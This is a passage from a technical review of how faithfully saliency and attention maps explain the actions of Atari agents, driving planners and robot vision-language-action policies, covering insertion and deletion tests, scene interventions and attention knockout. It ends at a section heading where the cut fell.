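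The two wins for random maps were very narrow, and scores varied a lot between states, with standard deviations for random maps of 1.2 in Frostbite and 4.2 in Space Invaders. Both were effectively ties, though a tie with random maps is still a poor result. With random colours, only RISE beat random maps on state value in Pac-Man and Frostbite.

The fill-in used to make a map turned out to matter as much as the method. All the occlusion and SARFA maps in the table used black. Huber and colleagues then made new maps with grey patches for occlusion and blur for SARFA:

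| Method, output and game | Fill-in used for the map | Score with black | Score with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, state value, Pac-Man | Black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| | Grey | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Occlusion, state value, Frostbite | Black | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| | Grey | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| SARFA, advantage, Pac-Man | Black | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| | Blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |

On Pac-Man, changing the occlusion patch from black to grey moved occlusion from the best score in the black test to below the random maps, and had the opposite effect in the test with random colours. A likely reason is that a black patch over empty black space changes nothing, so the map marks only things the game has drawn. A grey patch there adds an object, so the map also marks places where a new object would disturb the agent. Random colours average out to grey, which may explain why maps made with grey do well in that test.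 The two maps measure the agent's response to different changes, so both may be correct.

High scores on state value are also hard to interpret. The scores are divided by the value of the complete frame, so 3.08 means that the agent valued partly hidden frames about three times as highly as the complete one, on average. Frames with low values may be part of the cause, since Q-values were around 1 in some Pac-Man states and around 50 in others, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. Threats are another possible cause. Hiding a ghost can raise the agent's estimate of the points to come. Occlusion then gives the ghost a negative score, so the test reveals it last and the curve stays high. The blur method squares its changes, so the ghost gets a high score, is revealed early and lowers the curve. The test would then penalise the blur method for correctly marking the ghost as influential.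 A pedestrian could have the same effect in a test of a driving network that predicts how well a trip will go.

Huber and colleagues also tuned the methods on the insertion test itself. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings on 10 states from the same stream of play as the final 1,000 Pac-Man states, and kept the best settings that took at most three seconds per map. This time limit affected some methods a lot. SARFA's tuning score was 7.03 with circles one pixel in radius but 1.46 with a radius of two. The benchmark used the larger circles because maps made with the smaller ones took 12 seconds each, so SARFA might have done better with a longer limit.

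### How consistent the scores are

Huber and colleagues used several versions of the test because of earlier results on image classifiers. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image with either the average colour or random colours.

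When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input did best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, but SHAP did best if they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, which is like running the last part of an insertion test backwards, the ranking of the methods reversed. The edge detector was then among the best, although its maps don't depend on the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this order favours edge-like maps because such maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information.

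The rankings also varied from image to image. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. The highest value in any version of the test was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. An average over 1,000 frames may therefore be a poor guide to which method to trust for the one frame in which a car failed to brake.

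Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, but later work on other networks has found similar disagreements. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) shows that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank methods differently. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which covers networks that label every pixel, also found that insertion and deletion ranked the methods differently, and that insertion tended to favour broader maps.

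Even a very good score leaves some doubt about how the network produced its output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that neither test checks whether the network processes an altered image through the same internal pathway as the original. This could be a particular problem for a VLA, which also receives an instruction and the robot's state. It might still predict the right movement from those inputs when most of the camera image is hidden, and an insertion test would attribute the prediction to whichever few pixels were visible.

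### Attention clusters on real roads

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, used a simple form of deletion on real driving videos. They trained a network with an attention module to predict steering from a single front camera, and filtered its attention maps in six steps:

1. The network reduces an 80-by-160 image to a grid of 10 by 20 cells, and the attention module gives each cell a weight.
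2. The researchers enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the image and smooth it.
3. They sample 500 points at random, with more points where the weights are higher.
4. A clustering algorithm groups points that are close together in position and time, and discards isolated ones.
5. The researchers draw a convex outline around each cluster in a frame and set all the pixels inside it to zero.
6. They run the network again and measure how much worse its steering prediction becomes. If hiding a cluster has no effect, they delete it from the map.

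By this test, 62% of the clusters had no causal effect in about seven hours of highway and city driving recordings from the company Comma.ai, and 58% had none in about an hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to pick out everything that might matter before later layers select what does. For example, the network attends to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand.

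These percentages depend on how small an effect counts as no effect, and the paper gives no threshold. Almost any edit shifts the steering angle slightly, so the researchers must have used some threshold. A stricter one would have produced higher percentages.

It is also unclear whether they measured a loss of accuracy, as in their description of the method, or an effect on the output, as in their conclusion. Suppose the human driver steered 5 degrees and the network predicted 7. If hiding a bush changes the prediction to 6, the output has changed but the accuracy has improved. The bush would count as causal if they measured the effect on the output, but as spurious if they measured the loss of accuracy. Such cases may be common, because the network's average error on the Comma.ai test data was about 2.5 degrees.

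The test could wrongly discard some regions and wrongly keep others. If two lane lines are redundant, hiding one cluster at a time could remove both from the map, because the other line is still visible each time. A black polygon may also disturb the network whatever it covers, which would make an unimportant region seem to matter. Kim and Canny could have estimated how often this second error occurs by hiding randomly placed polygons of the same size, but they report no such comparison. Their results are good evidence that many highly weighted regions have little effect on their own, but 62% and 58% are not reliable estimates of how many.

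### Newer tests on driving

A deletion score also depends on the strength of the initial output. If a pedestrian detector's confidence starts at 0.90 in one image and 0.45 in another, and falls at the same relative rate in both, the area under the deletion curve is twice as large for the first image, although the two maps are equally good. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) corrects for this by comparing only images with similar initial confidence. The study used one detector and two street-video datasets, PIE and JAAD. Among images with mid-range initial confidence, maps from D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors, still scored worse on PIE than on JAAD.

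The study concludes that engineers should validate maps separately for each setting in which a vehicle will drive. This is indirect evidence about driving policies, because a detector finds pedestrians but doesn't choose actions. But if a score does not carry over between two collections of street video with the same network and method, it is unlikely to carry over from an Atari game to a street.

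*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tests six driving policies by removing a pedestrian from recorded images and measuring how much the planned path for the next 2.5 seconds changes. It includes two checks that would have strengthened Kim and Canny's test. The first uses a separate detector to check whether the removal worked. The detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. The second changes the lighting of the whole image, which should not affect the correct path. A policy that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting should react much more to the removal than to the lighting change. If it reacts about equally to both, it may only be responding to image edits in general.

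Researchers have also measured fidelity for six-camera planners and for Zhang and colleagues' Interventional Significance Score, which a later section covers.

### Hiding a robot's inputs while it works

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, ran deletion and insertion tests in closed loop, so hiding information could affect the rest of the task. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, on 30 simulated tasks. They divided each task into three to six phases and hid one whole input, rather than regions of an image, during one phase. The input was the view from a fixed camera, the view from the wrist camera, the robot's own state, or the instruction. They call each combination of a phase and an input a block.

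They ranked the blocks in several ways and then hid or kept up to five of the top-ranked blocks. The score is based on how often the robot completed the task. The deletion score here measures lost success, so higher is better in both columns:

| How the blocks were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Success lost when only that block is hidden | 0.780 | 0.017 |
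| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Most attribution maps for robots are based on the immediate change in the action. Ranking by this change did much better than a random order but worse than ranking by the Shapley values, which Kim and Park had computed by running tasks to the end. Part of this gap comes from the design of the test, which favored the Shapley values because they measure task success with the same fill-in as the test. The tuned Atari methods had a similar advantage. The result still shows that a ranking based on the next movement can miss information that the robot needs to finish the task.

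The insertion scores are low for every ranking because a robot with at most five working blocks out of 12 to 24 usually fails. When nearly every run fails, the test can't distinguish well between good and bad rankings. Insertion on Atari doesn't have this problem because it measures a number that can rise gradually.

Kim and Park compared four fill-ins for the camera views: the average image from the tasks, plain grey, blur and noise. The resulting block rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, so the fill-in mattered much less than it did on Atari. This may not hold for maps of image regions, for two reasons. Hiding a whole camera view leaves no patch with visible edges for the policy to react to. Kim and Park also appear to have replaced the robot's state and the instruction in the same way each time, so the replacements for half of the blocks did not change between fill-ins.

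Closed-loop tests require many runs. A task with five phases has 20 blocks, and Kim and Park added them back one at a time in 128 random orders. This takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 simulated runs for each fill-in, which is impractical on a real arm. Scoring hundreds of image regions this way would be slow even in simulation. Some researchers have instead run robots with part of the image masked, as the section on attention discusses.

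### Do the rankings agree across settings?

The tests differ too much for a direct comparison:

| Study | Agent | Fill-in | Output scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Four Atari agents | Black, random colours | Relative Q-value, advantage |
| Kim and Canny | Steering network | Zeros | Loss of steering accuracy |
| *Beyond the Leaderboard* | Six driving policies | Image edited to remove a pedestrian | Change in planned path |
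| Kim and Park | One VLA | Average image, grey, blur, noise | Task success |

These studies also don't compare the same attribution methods. Huber and colleagues ranked five, Kim and Canny filtered the output of one, and Kim and Park ranked whole inputs, so their results can't show whether SARFA, for example, would beat occlusion on a car. The Atari results alone give little reason to expect a stable ranking. Occlusion scored highest on state value with black fill-in in Pac-Man, but in Breakout it came behind RISE and all three versions of LIME.

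The choice of which output to measure may matter even more on robots than in games. A robot can correct a disturbed movement a moment later and still finish the task, so the same image region would score high if the test measures immediate action and low if it measures performance. According to Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers commonly measure fidelity as the performance an agent loses when they remove the features marked as important, and they also check that removing the unmarked features changes little. Huber and colleagues instead measured the agent's estimates for single frames, so even two tests on the same Atari agent can use different standards.

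For a car or robot, an engineer can choose a fill-in that matches a real fault, such as black for tape over the lens or blur for a wet or dirty lens. A map that passes an insertion test with blur may help show which parts of the view must stay clean.

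## Tests that change the scene itself

Changing the scene itself, for example by removing a pedestrian from a simulation, tests what made an agent act more directly than editing pixels does. Researchers have compared the results of such changes with attribution maps mostly in Atari games. The few comparisons on driving use planners that receive a description of the scene instead of camera images. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a household robot, a robot arm or a physical vehicle.

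### Three kinds of change

A game program keeps a state, such as the position of the ball and the bricks that remain, and draws each frame from it. Blur or a black patch alters only the finished frame, while a scene intervention alters the state and lets the program draw the frame as usual. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* distinguishes three kinds of change by what they alter:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
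|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Blurring the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Reflecting the game from left to right |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that changes more than the tester intended. Whether an operation is fat-handed can depend on the setting. Reflecting a Breakout screen keeps the ball, paddle and bricks in the same relation to each other, but reflecting a street scene puts the traffic on the wrong side of the road.

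In a driving simulator, a tester can easily make a fat-hand change without noticing. Suppose the car ahead is also braking for the pedestrian. If the tester removes the pedestrian at the start of the run, the car ahead never brakes, and the tested car may keep its speed for that reason alone. Removing the pedestrian for a single moment instead leaves the car ahead braking for no visible reason, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

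### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, the researchers used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which a tester can set any part of the state. They trained agents with A2C, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and wrote each claim in the fixed form described earlier. They then changed the state and measured the average saliency in a box around the objects.

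The claim about Breakout was that, because the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and aim the ball at it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. The researchers tested this by shifting the whole wall of bricks sideways. Saliency on the tunnel fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right of the original frame, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. Finally, they reflected the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. The original saliency pattern did not reappear around the tunnel in either reflection. They concluded that saliency depended heavily on location, so the presence of a tunnel could not explain it.

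This is good evidence that the agent doesn't recognise tunnels in general, but weaker evidence that the saliency map is wrong. An agent that has mostly dug tunnels on one side may have learned nothing about tunnels elsewhere, in which case a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. The map would be wrong if the agent still aimed at the moved tunnel but the map no longer highlighted it. The researchers can't check this because they measured saliency but not where the agent sent the ball.

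### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player must travel along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have learned which action to take at each score and used the score to follow a familiar route.

To test this, the researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early. Resetting or randomising the score did particular harm. The saliency of the score nevertheless stayed close to its original course. The table shows how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in saliency:

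| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Jacobian maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not listed |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5–20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1–20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the largest correlation, 0.286, means that the change in saliency accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the change in reward. Part of that correlation may arise because, after the agent died, the researchers set its saliency to zero and held its reward at the last value. Both numbers then fall behind those in the original run, which can produce a positive correlation by itself.

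The paper's text reports that only one of the four object-map correlations is statistically significant, but its results table shows three, all but the one for the fixed score. The p-values also seem to be calculated as if 1,000 consecutive steps were independent observations, which they are not, so the size of the correlations is a better guide.

These results partly support the maps, because the maps highlighted the score and changing it did affect play. But the maps didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would hurt its play most. Even a faithful map could have this limitation, because hiding the score display may change the network's output by the same amount whether the display reads 0 or 150. Similarly, a car's map could show that a speed-limit sign matters without showing what the car would do if the number on it changed.

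### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The researchers also noticed that enemies near the player seemed brighter, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid them. They recorded the distance and saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured saliency again. In the table, a negative correlation means that nearer enemies were brighter.

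| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would match the listed p-value of 0.35. With that correction, the object maps show a clear relationship in the expected direction for only one enemy during normal play, and for none when the researchers moved the enemies.

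The researchers also report no correlation for the blur maps, but in normal play all five values are negative and well beyond chance by the paper's own p-values. The relationship mostly disappeared when they moved the enemies. Nearby enemies may have been brighter mainly because of where on the board the player tends to meet them, not because they were close. Someone who only watched the maps would have seen a real pattern but could easily have explained it wrongly.

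All these experiments used two games, one training algorithm and agents without memory. The researchers warn that repeated changes would not work well on agents with memory, because they can remember what they saw before. On a robot with memory, the tester would have to restart the run for each change.

The experiments also assume that a learned concept keeps its saliency when it moves. This is reasonable for a tunnel in Breakout, but a pedestrian who moves from the crossing to the pavement should matter less to a car. Researchers testing a driving agent would therefore need to specify in advance whether each move should change the car's response.

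### Hiding the opponent in Pong

Greydanus and colleagues inferred from a map that their Pong agent hardly tracked the ball, but they did not test this by changing the game. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) later changed the game for agents they had trained themselves. These agents scored well, and their maps suggested sensible reasons for each action. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible and left it in play, the agent could not even catch the ball.

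The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can learn to place its own paddle by watching the opponent. A map that highlights the ball and both paddles could equally come from an agent that follows the ball or one that depends on the opponent, and only changing the game distinguished the two.

Hiding the opponent also produces frames the agent never saw in training, which could cause some of the failure. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this problem in another variant, where the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. A comparable driving test could keep the car ahead in view but make it brake later than the cars in the training data, to see whether the tested car responds to the hazard or copies the car ahead.

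### Shifting parts of a road image

An early test on driving moved the highlighted regions instead of hiding them. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues studied PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that takes a front-camera image and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius. To make a map, they averaged the activity in each convolutional layer, enlarged the top layer's average, multiplied it by the average from the layer below, and repeated this down to the image. The calculation does not use the steering output, so it takes a separate test to find out whether the highlighted regions affect steering.

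They split each image into the highlighted pixels, with a 30-pixel margin around them, and everything else. They then shifted one part sideways, kept the other in place, and measured the median change in the steering output, 1/r, over 200 images. Shifting the highlighted part changed the steering roughly in proportion to the shift, and almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting everything else had a much smaller effect.

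This test is more demanding than a deletion test in one respect, because shifting a lane line shows whether the steering follows it in the right direction and by a consistent amount. Hiding the line shows only that the output changes. But the margin makes the result less precise, because it turns a line one pixel wide into a band 61 pixels wide, so the shifted part may include much of the road. Bojarski and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen regions of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the number of pixels shifted.

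The shift is a distortion in the classification above because it changes pixels without changing the road or the car's position. When a real car drifts sideways, nearby objects move further across the image than distant ones, and no gap opens between a lane line and the asphalt around it. The test was also open-loop, using recorded images.

### Removing traffic from a planner's input

Some driving networks receive a scene description prepared by other software, which makes an object much easier to remove. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) studies a planner at Waymo whose input is a set of top-down drawings. Separate drawings show the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, so a researcher can erase all the vehicles without leaving a hole in the road.

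Kim and Bansal added an attention map to this planner, then removed vehicles or turned red lights green. In one example, the attention moved from the vehicles ahead to a stop sign. In another, it moved from the red lights to the vehicles ahead. Both changes make sense because each new target is another reason to slow down or stop. However, these are selected examples, and they show only how the attention changed, not whether the planned path changed too.

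The planner's design also limits what the map can show. Information about the road layout bypasses the attention through a second route to the part that plans the path, so the map could be dark over a bend that strongly affects the path. Kim and Bansal present failures, such as a map that is dark over the oncoming lanes at an intersection, and acknowledge that either the planner or the map could be at fault. Adding a car to the oncoming lane and checking whether the path changes would help determine which.

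Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022), in *PlanT*, tested their maps indirectly, by measuring how well a separate rule-based driver performed when it saw only one vehicle at a time. PlanT is a transformer that receives a list of vehicles and the intended route in the driving simulator CARLA. When the driver saw only the vehicle that received the most attention from PlanT, it kept 96.82% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.13% when it saw only the nearest vehicle. When the researchers instead chose the vehicle whose removal most changed a second planner's planned path, the driver kept 82.83%.

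These results show that PlanT's attention picks out vehicles that the rule-based driver needs as input, but not that PlanT itself needs them, so they are closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. The comparison with the second planner is also hard to interpret because both the planner and the method differ.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, ran the direct test on the successor, PlanT 2.0. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed one object at a time and measured the change in planned speed, Δv, and the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths, Δp. They defined an object's relevance as

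R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, Δp / 1.5 m)

and counted the object as relevant if R was above 1. The two divisors represent noise. Listing the same objects in a different order also changes the plan slightly, and 99% of those changes were below 2.0 metres per second and 1.5 metres.

They combined the attention weights in three ways, the most sensitive of which added them up over all layers and heads. They then ranked the objects by attention and looked for the first place where one object's score was more than β times the next. Every object above that gap counted as flagged. A low β finds more of the relevant objects, while a high β gives fewer false alarms. The table shows the best result for each purpose, so a user could not get both at once:

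| Road | Relevant objects flagged, if the scene has one | If it has two | Flagged objects that are relevant, if one is flagged | If two are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane each way, straight | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| One lane each way, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

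Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute the 98.3% mainly to the method's tendency to flag whatever is directly ahead. On a single-lane road, that is usually the only object that could matter. In scenes with two relevant objects, the method found about half of them, roughly what it would get by finding one per scene. In one of their examples, it flagged a car leaving the intersection and missed another crossing the planned path.

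The low percentages for flagged objects are harder to interpret. Many scenes on a straight road probably contain no relevant object, so anything flagged in them is a false alarm. The threshold for relevance is also high, since an object that lowers the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second (5.4 kilometres per hour) counts as irrelevant. Removing objects one at a time can also miss redundant ones, such as two stopped cars in a queue, and attention to them would then count as a false alarm.

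Even so, the missed objects are strong evidence against using this planner's attention as a list of what affects its driving. Because the planner attends to entries in an object list, the result doesn't show how well Grad-CAM or RISE would work on camera images.

A correct list of relevant objects can also leave out the most serious fault. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, and then to the side of the road. The planner swerved as if the site were still in its own lane. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign, the planner did not react to the obstacle. A map highlighting the cones would have been accurate in the original scene and would probably have reassured an engineer, but it would not have shown that the planner responded to the cones without properly using their position.

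The same paper describes a fault that an image map can't show directly. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car in four scenes where oncoming traffic blocked an overtaking manoeuvre. When the car was turned about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the traffic. The rule-based driver that supplied the training data began to turn only when the road was free, so the planner had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it was safe to go.

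### Robots that reach for missing objects

Researchers have also removed objects from robot scenes, but without comparing the results with an attention or saliency map. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a test of VLAs on simulated tasks, the bottle of salad dressing that a robot arm was supposed to pick up was removed. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a related test with 20 runs for every combination of requested and displayed object. The policies tended to grasp whatever object was there, even if the instruction named a different one.

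These results would help check whether a map that highlights the bottle shows that the policy has learned to locate it and send the gripper there. Reaching for the empty spot is evidence against this, but not conclusive, because the policy may use the bottle's position when it can see the bottle and fall back on the usual place when it can't. Moving the bottle by 10 centimetres would be a more direct test, because the gripper should follow the bottle if the policy locates it.

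### What these tests need

A scene test needs control over the scene, runs that are similar enough to compare, and labels that connect regions of the map to objects. Settings differ a good deal in how much of this they offer:

| Setting | Control of the scene | Repeatable runs | Labelled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games in ToyBox | Any part of the state | Yes, for the games tested | Exact positions |
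| CARLA, planner with an object list | Add, move or delete entries | Yes, if the order of the list is fixed | Part of the input |
| CARLA, camera-based driving | Move objects and render again | Yes, if traffic and random numbers are fixed | Available from the simulator |
| Recorded road video | Edit every camera view and frame | The clip repeats, but the car can't affect it | Masks that people must check |
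| Simulated homes and robot arms | Move objects and render again | Yes, if the starting state and noise are fixed | Available from the simulator |
| Physical cars and robots | Move objects by hand | Only approximately | Need a separate detector or manual labels |

Household simulators already supply most of what a tester needs. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) used AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms that provides object outlines, exact positions and the places an agent can reach. Their paper, *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, used this information to study the agents' internal memory and did not move objects to test an attention or saliency map. They sent every agent along the same routes, which people had chosen in advance. A scene test could do the same, since two agents that choose their own routes soon see different things.

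Scoring objects from a map takes an extra step. For VLAs, *OGAM* (2026) uses object outlines to convert attention on image patches into a share for each object. These shares can depend strongly on the method used to make the map. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gradient, averaged-gradient and perturbation maps of a custom Pong game all placed more than 60% of their total on the background, while a method that passes relevance backwards through the network placed more on the objects. The researchers count this in favour of the last method, but it is evidence only that the map is plausible. A tester should choose the method before seeing which one gives the expected objects the highest share.

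Changing the scene in recorded video takes much more preparation. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects from real driving footage to test whether three VLAs' written reasons match their actions. For one model, they needed 1,403 outlines to remove 164 objects, because each object appears in several frames and sometimes in several cameras. They also had to remove shadows and reflections, and they rejected edits that left traces such as the red glare of a deleted car's tail lights. Attribution researchers could reuse this procedure.

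Physical trials avoid doubts about rendering but need many repetitions. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of trials, and moving a highlighted object lowers this to 60%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need about 80 trials in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Measuring the gripper's path instead of success would usually take fewer trials, because each trial gives a distance instead of a yes or no. The tester would also need to repeat the unchanged scene several times to learn how much the path normally varies.

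## Attention weights and what happens when attention is cut

Scene tests need a simulator or dozens of physical trials, whereas a VLA computes attention weights every time it acts. Researchers would save a lot of work if they could read those weights as a record of what the policy used. Whether they can do this depends on where the attention is in the network and whether information can bypass it.

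### When all visual information passes through the attention

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari agent in which attention is a bottleneck. The agent sends a series of queries to its view of the game and chooses its action from what the attention returns. They argue that a viewer can therefore directly see the information used to choose each action. The agent played about as well as the best agents of the time, and it learned to use separate queries for where something was and what it was.

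Their argument is strongest for the dark regions of a map. A bottleneck passes on only the weighted sum of the regions' vectors, so a region with a weight close to zero can hardly affect the action. A bright region may also have little effect, because its vector may be close to zero or later layers may not use it. In Kim and Canny's steering network, for example, the researchers hid the highlighted clusters one at a time and found that more than half had no effect.

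Dark regions can mislead too, because a region's weight depends on what is in it. An empty pavement may get almost no weight, but a child stepping onto it may get a lot. The map shows that the empty pavement contributed little, but the car could still respond to something that appears there. Even this reading of the map requires that everything influencing the action passes through the attention bottleneck in the current frame. An agent with a memory can act on something it attended to several frames ago, and in the Waymo planner described earlier, the road layout reached the planned path by a second route.

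### What changes in a deep transformer

A VLA has dozens of attention layers, and the mixing between positions described earlier can make a late layer's map misleading. Suppose an image has two patches, a mug and a wall. In the first layer, the vector at the wall's position takes 90% of its content from the mug and keeps 10% of its own, while the mug's vector stays the same. In the second layer, the part of the network that produces the action puts a weight of 0.8 on the wall's position and 0.2 on the mug's. A map of the second layer shows a bright wall, but the share of the content that came from the mug is

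0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92

Multiplying the attention weights through the layers gives the right answer here but is only a rough guide in a real transformer, where each layer also transforms the vectors and adds its input back to its output.

Researchers on language models had a similar argument in 2019. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the attention weights of text classifiers often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that changing the weights for one text at a time, with the rest of the network fixed, proves little, because a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. They trained whole networks to use different weights, and these weights were less useful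 than the original ones when transferred to a simpler model. On some tasks, equal weights on every word worked just as well, so attention could not have explained much there. Given both papers, whether attention explains a prediction still has to be tested for each network. The classifiers were also simpler than a VLA, with a single attention layer, although the layers below it had already mixed information from neighbouring words.

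### Cutting links in two robot policies

Attention knockout tests attention links by blocking them. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied it to two VLAs, π₀.₅ and OpenVLA, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. To block a link, they added a very large negative number to its score before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. They left the image, the instruction and the trained parameters unchanged.

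Both policies first encode the images and the instruction, then generate the action while attending to that encoding. The researchers blocked attention links in either stage or both, in all layers at once. Each number in the table is the percentage of 200 runs that succeeded. LIBERO-10 contains long tasks that usually have two steps.

| Policy | Blocked links | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
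|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| | Action to image | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Action to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| | Image to text and back, during encoding | 0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| | Image to text and back, plus action to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| | Action to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
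| | Action to text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | All access to the image, during encoding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

π₀.₅ failed almost every time when it could not attend to the image while generating the action. Blocking links does not always do such damage. When the researchers blocked only the words of the instruction at this stage, π₀.₅ lost an average of 1.3 points, compared with 95.9 points for the image.

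OpenVLA also failed on LIBERO-10 without these links, but it still completed 44% of the Spatial runs. Its text comes after the image patches in the input, so the text positions can collect visual information during encoding and pass it on. The last row supports this, because OpenVLA never succeeded when it had no access to the image during encoding. A map of attention from the action to the image does not show this indirect route.

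The results for π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10 also show that blocking information can make a policy fail even when it can often succeed without that information. Blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to 0%, and blocking the action's access to text reduced it to 39%. With both blocks, success was 71.5%, so the robot can often do these tasks without the exchange. A likely reason for the 0% is that text vectors encoded without the image are unlike any seen in training and disrupt the action, so blocking the action's access to them helps.

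With both blocks in place, the instruction should be able to reach the action only through the markers at the start and end of the text. The policy still completed 71.5% of the LIBERO-10 runs, presumably because the scene alone usually reveals which task to do. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, and the policy succeeded in 10.5% of those runs, about what it would get by picking a task at random.

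Those markers affected performance more than the instruction did. On LIBERO-10, blocking attention to the start marker and the newline during generation lowered π₀.₅'s score by 36 points, while blocking attention to the instruction's words lowered it by 7.5. The markers may have stored information during encoding. They may also have received a large share of the attention, in which case blocking them would have greatly increased the remaining weights. If an action position gives 0.6 of its attention to the markers, 0.3 to the image and 0.1 to the instruction, then blocking the markers raises the image to 0.75 and the instruction to 0.25. Later layers may never have received such a mixture in training.

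Shi, Ren and colleagues describe knockout as a test of necessity under one particular intervention, and leave tests of sufficiency to future work. They also blocked links in one part of the network at a time. Blocking image access only around the most sensitive layer of π₀.₅ reduced success on LIBERO-10 to 4%, whereas OpenVLA's sensitive regions were spread over more layers. An attention map from a single layer may therefore come from one that has little effect on task success.

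### Where the attention goes

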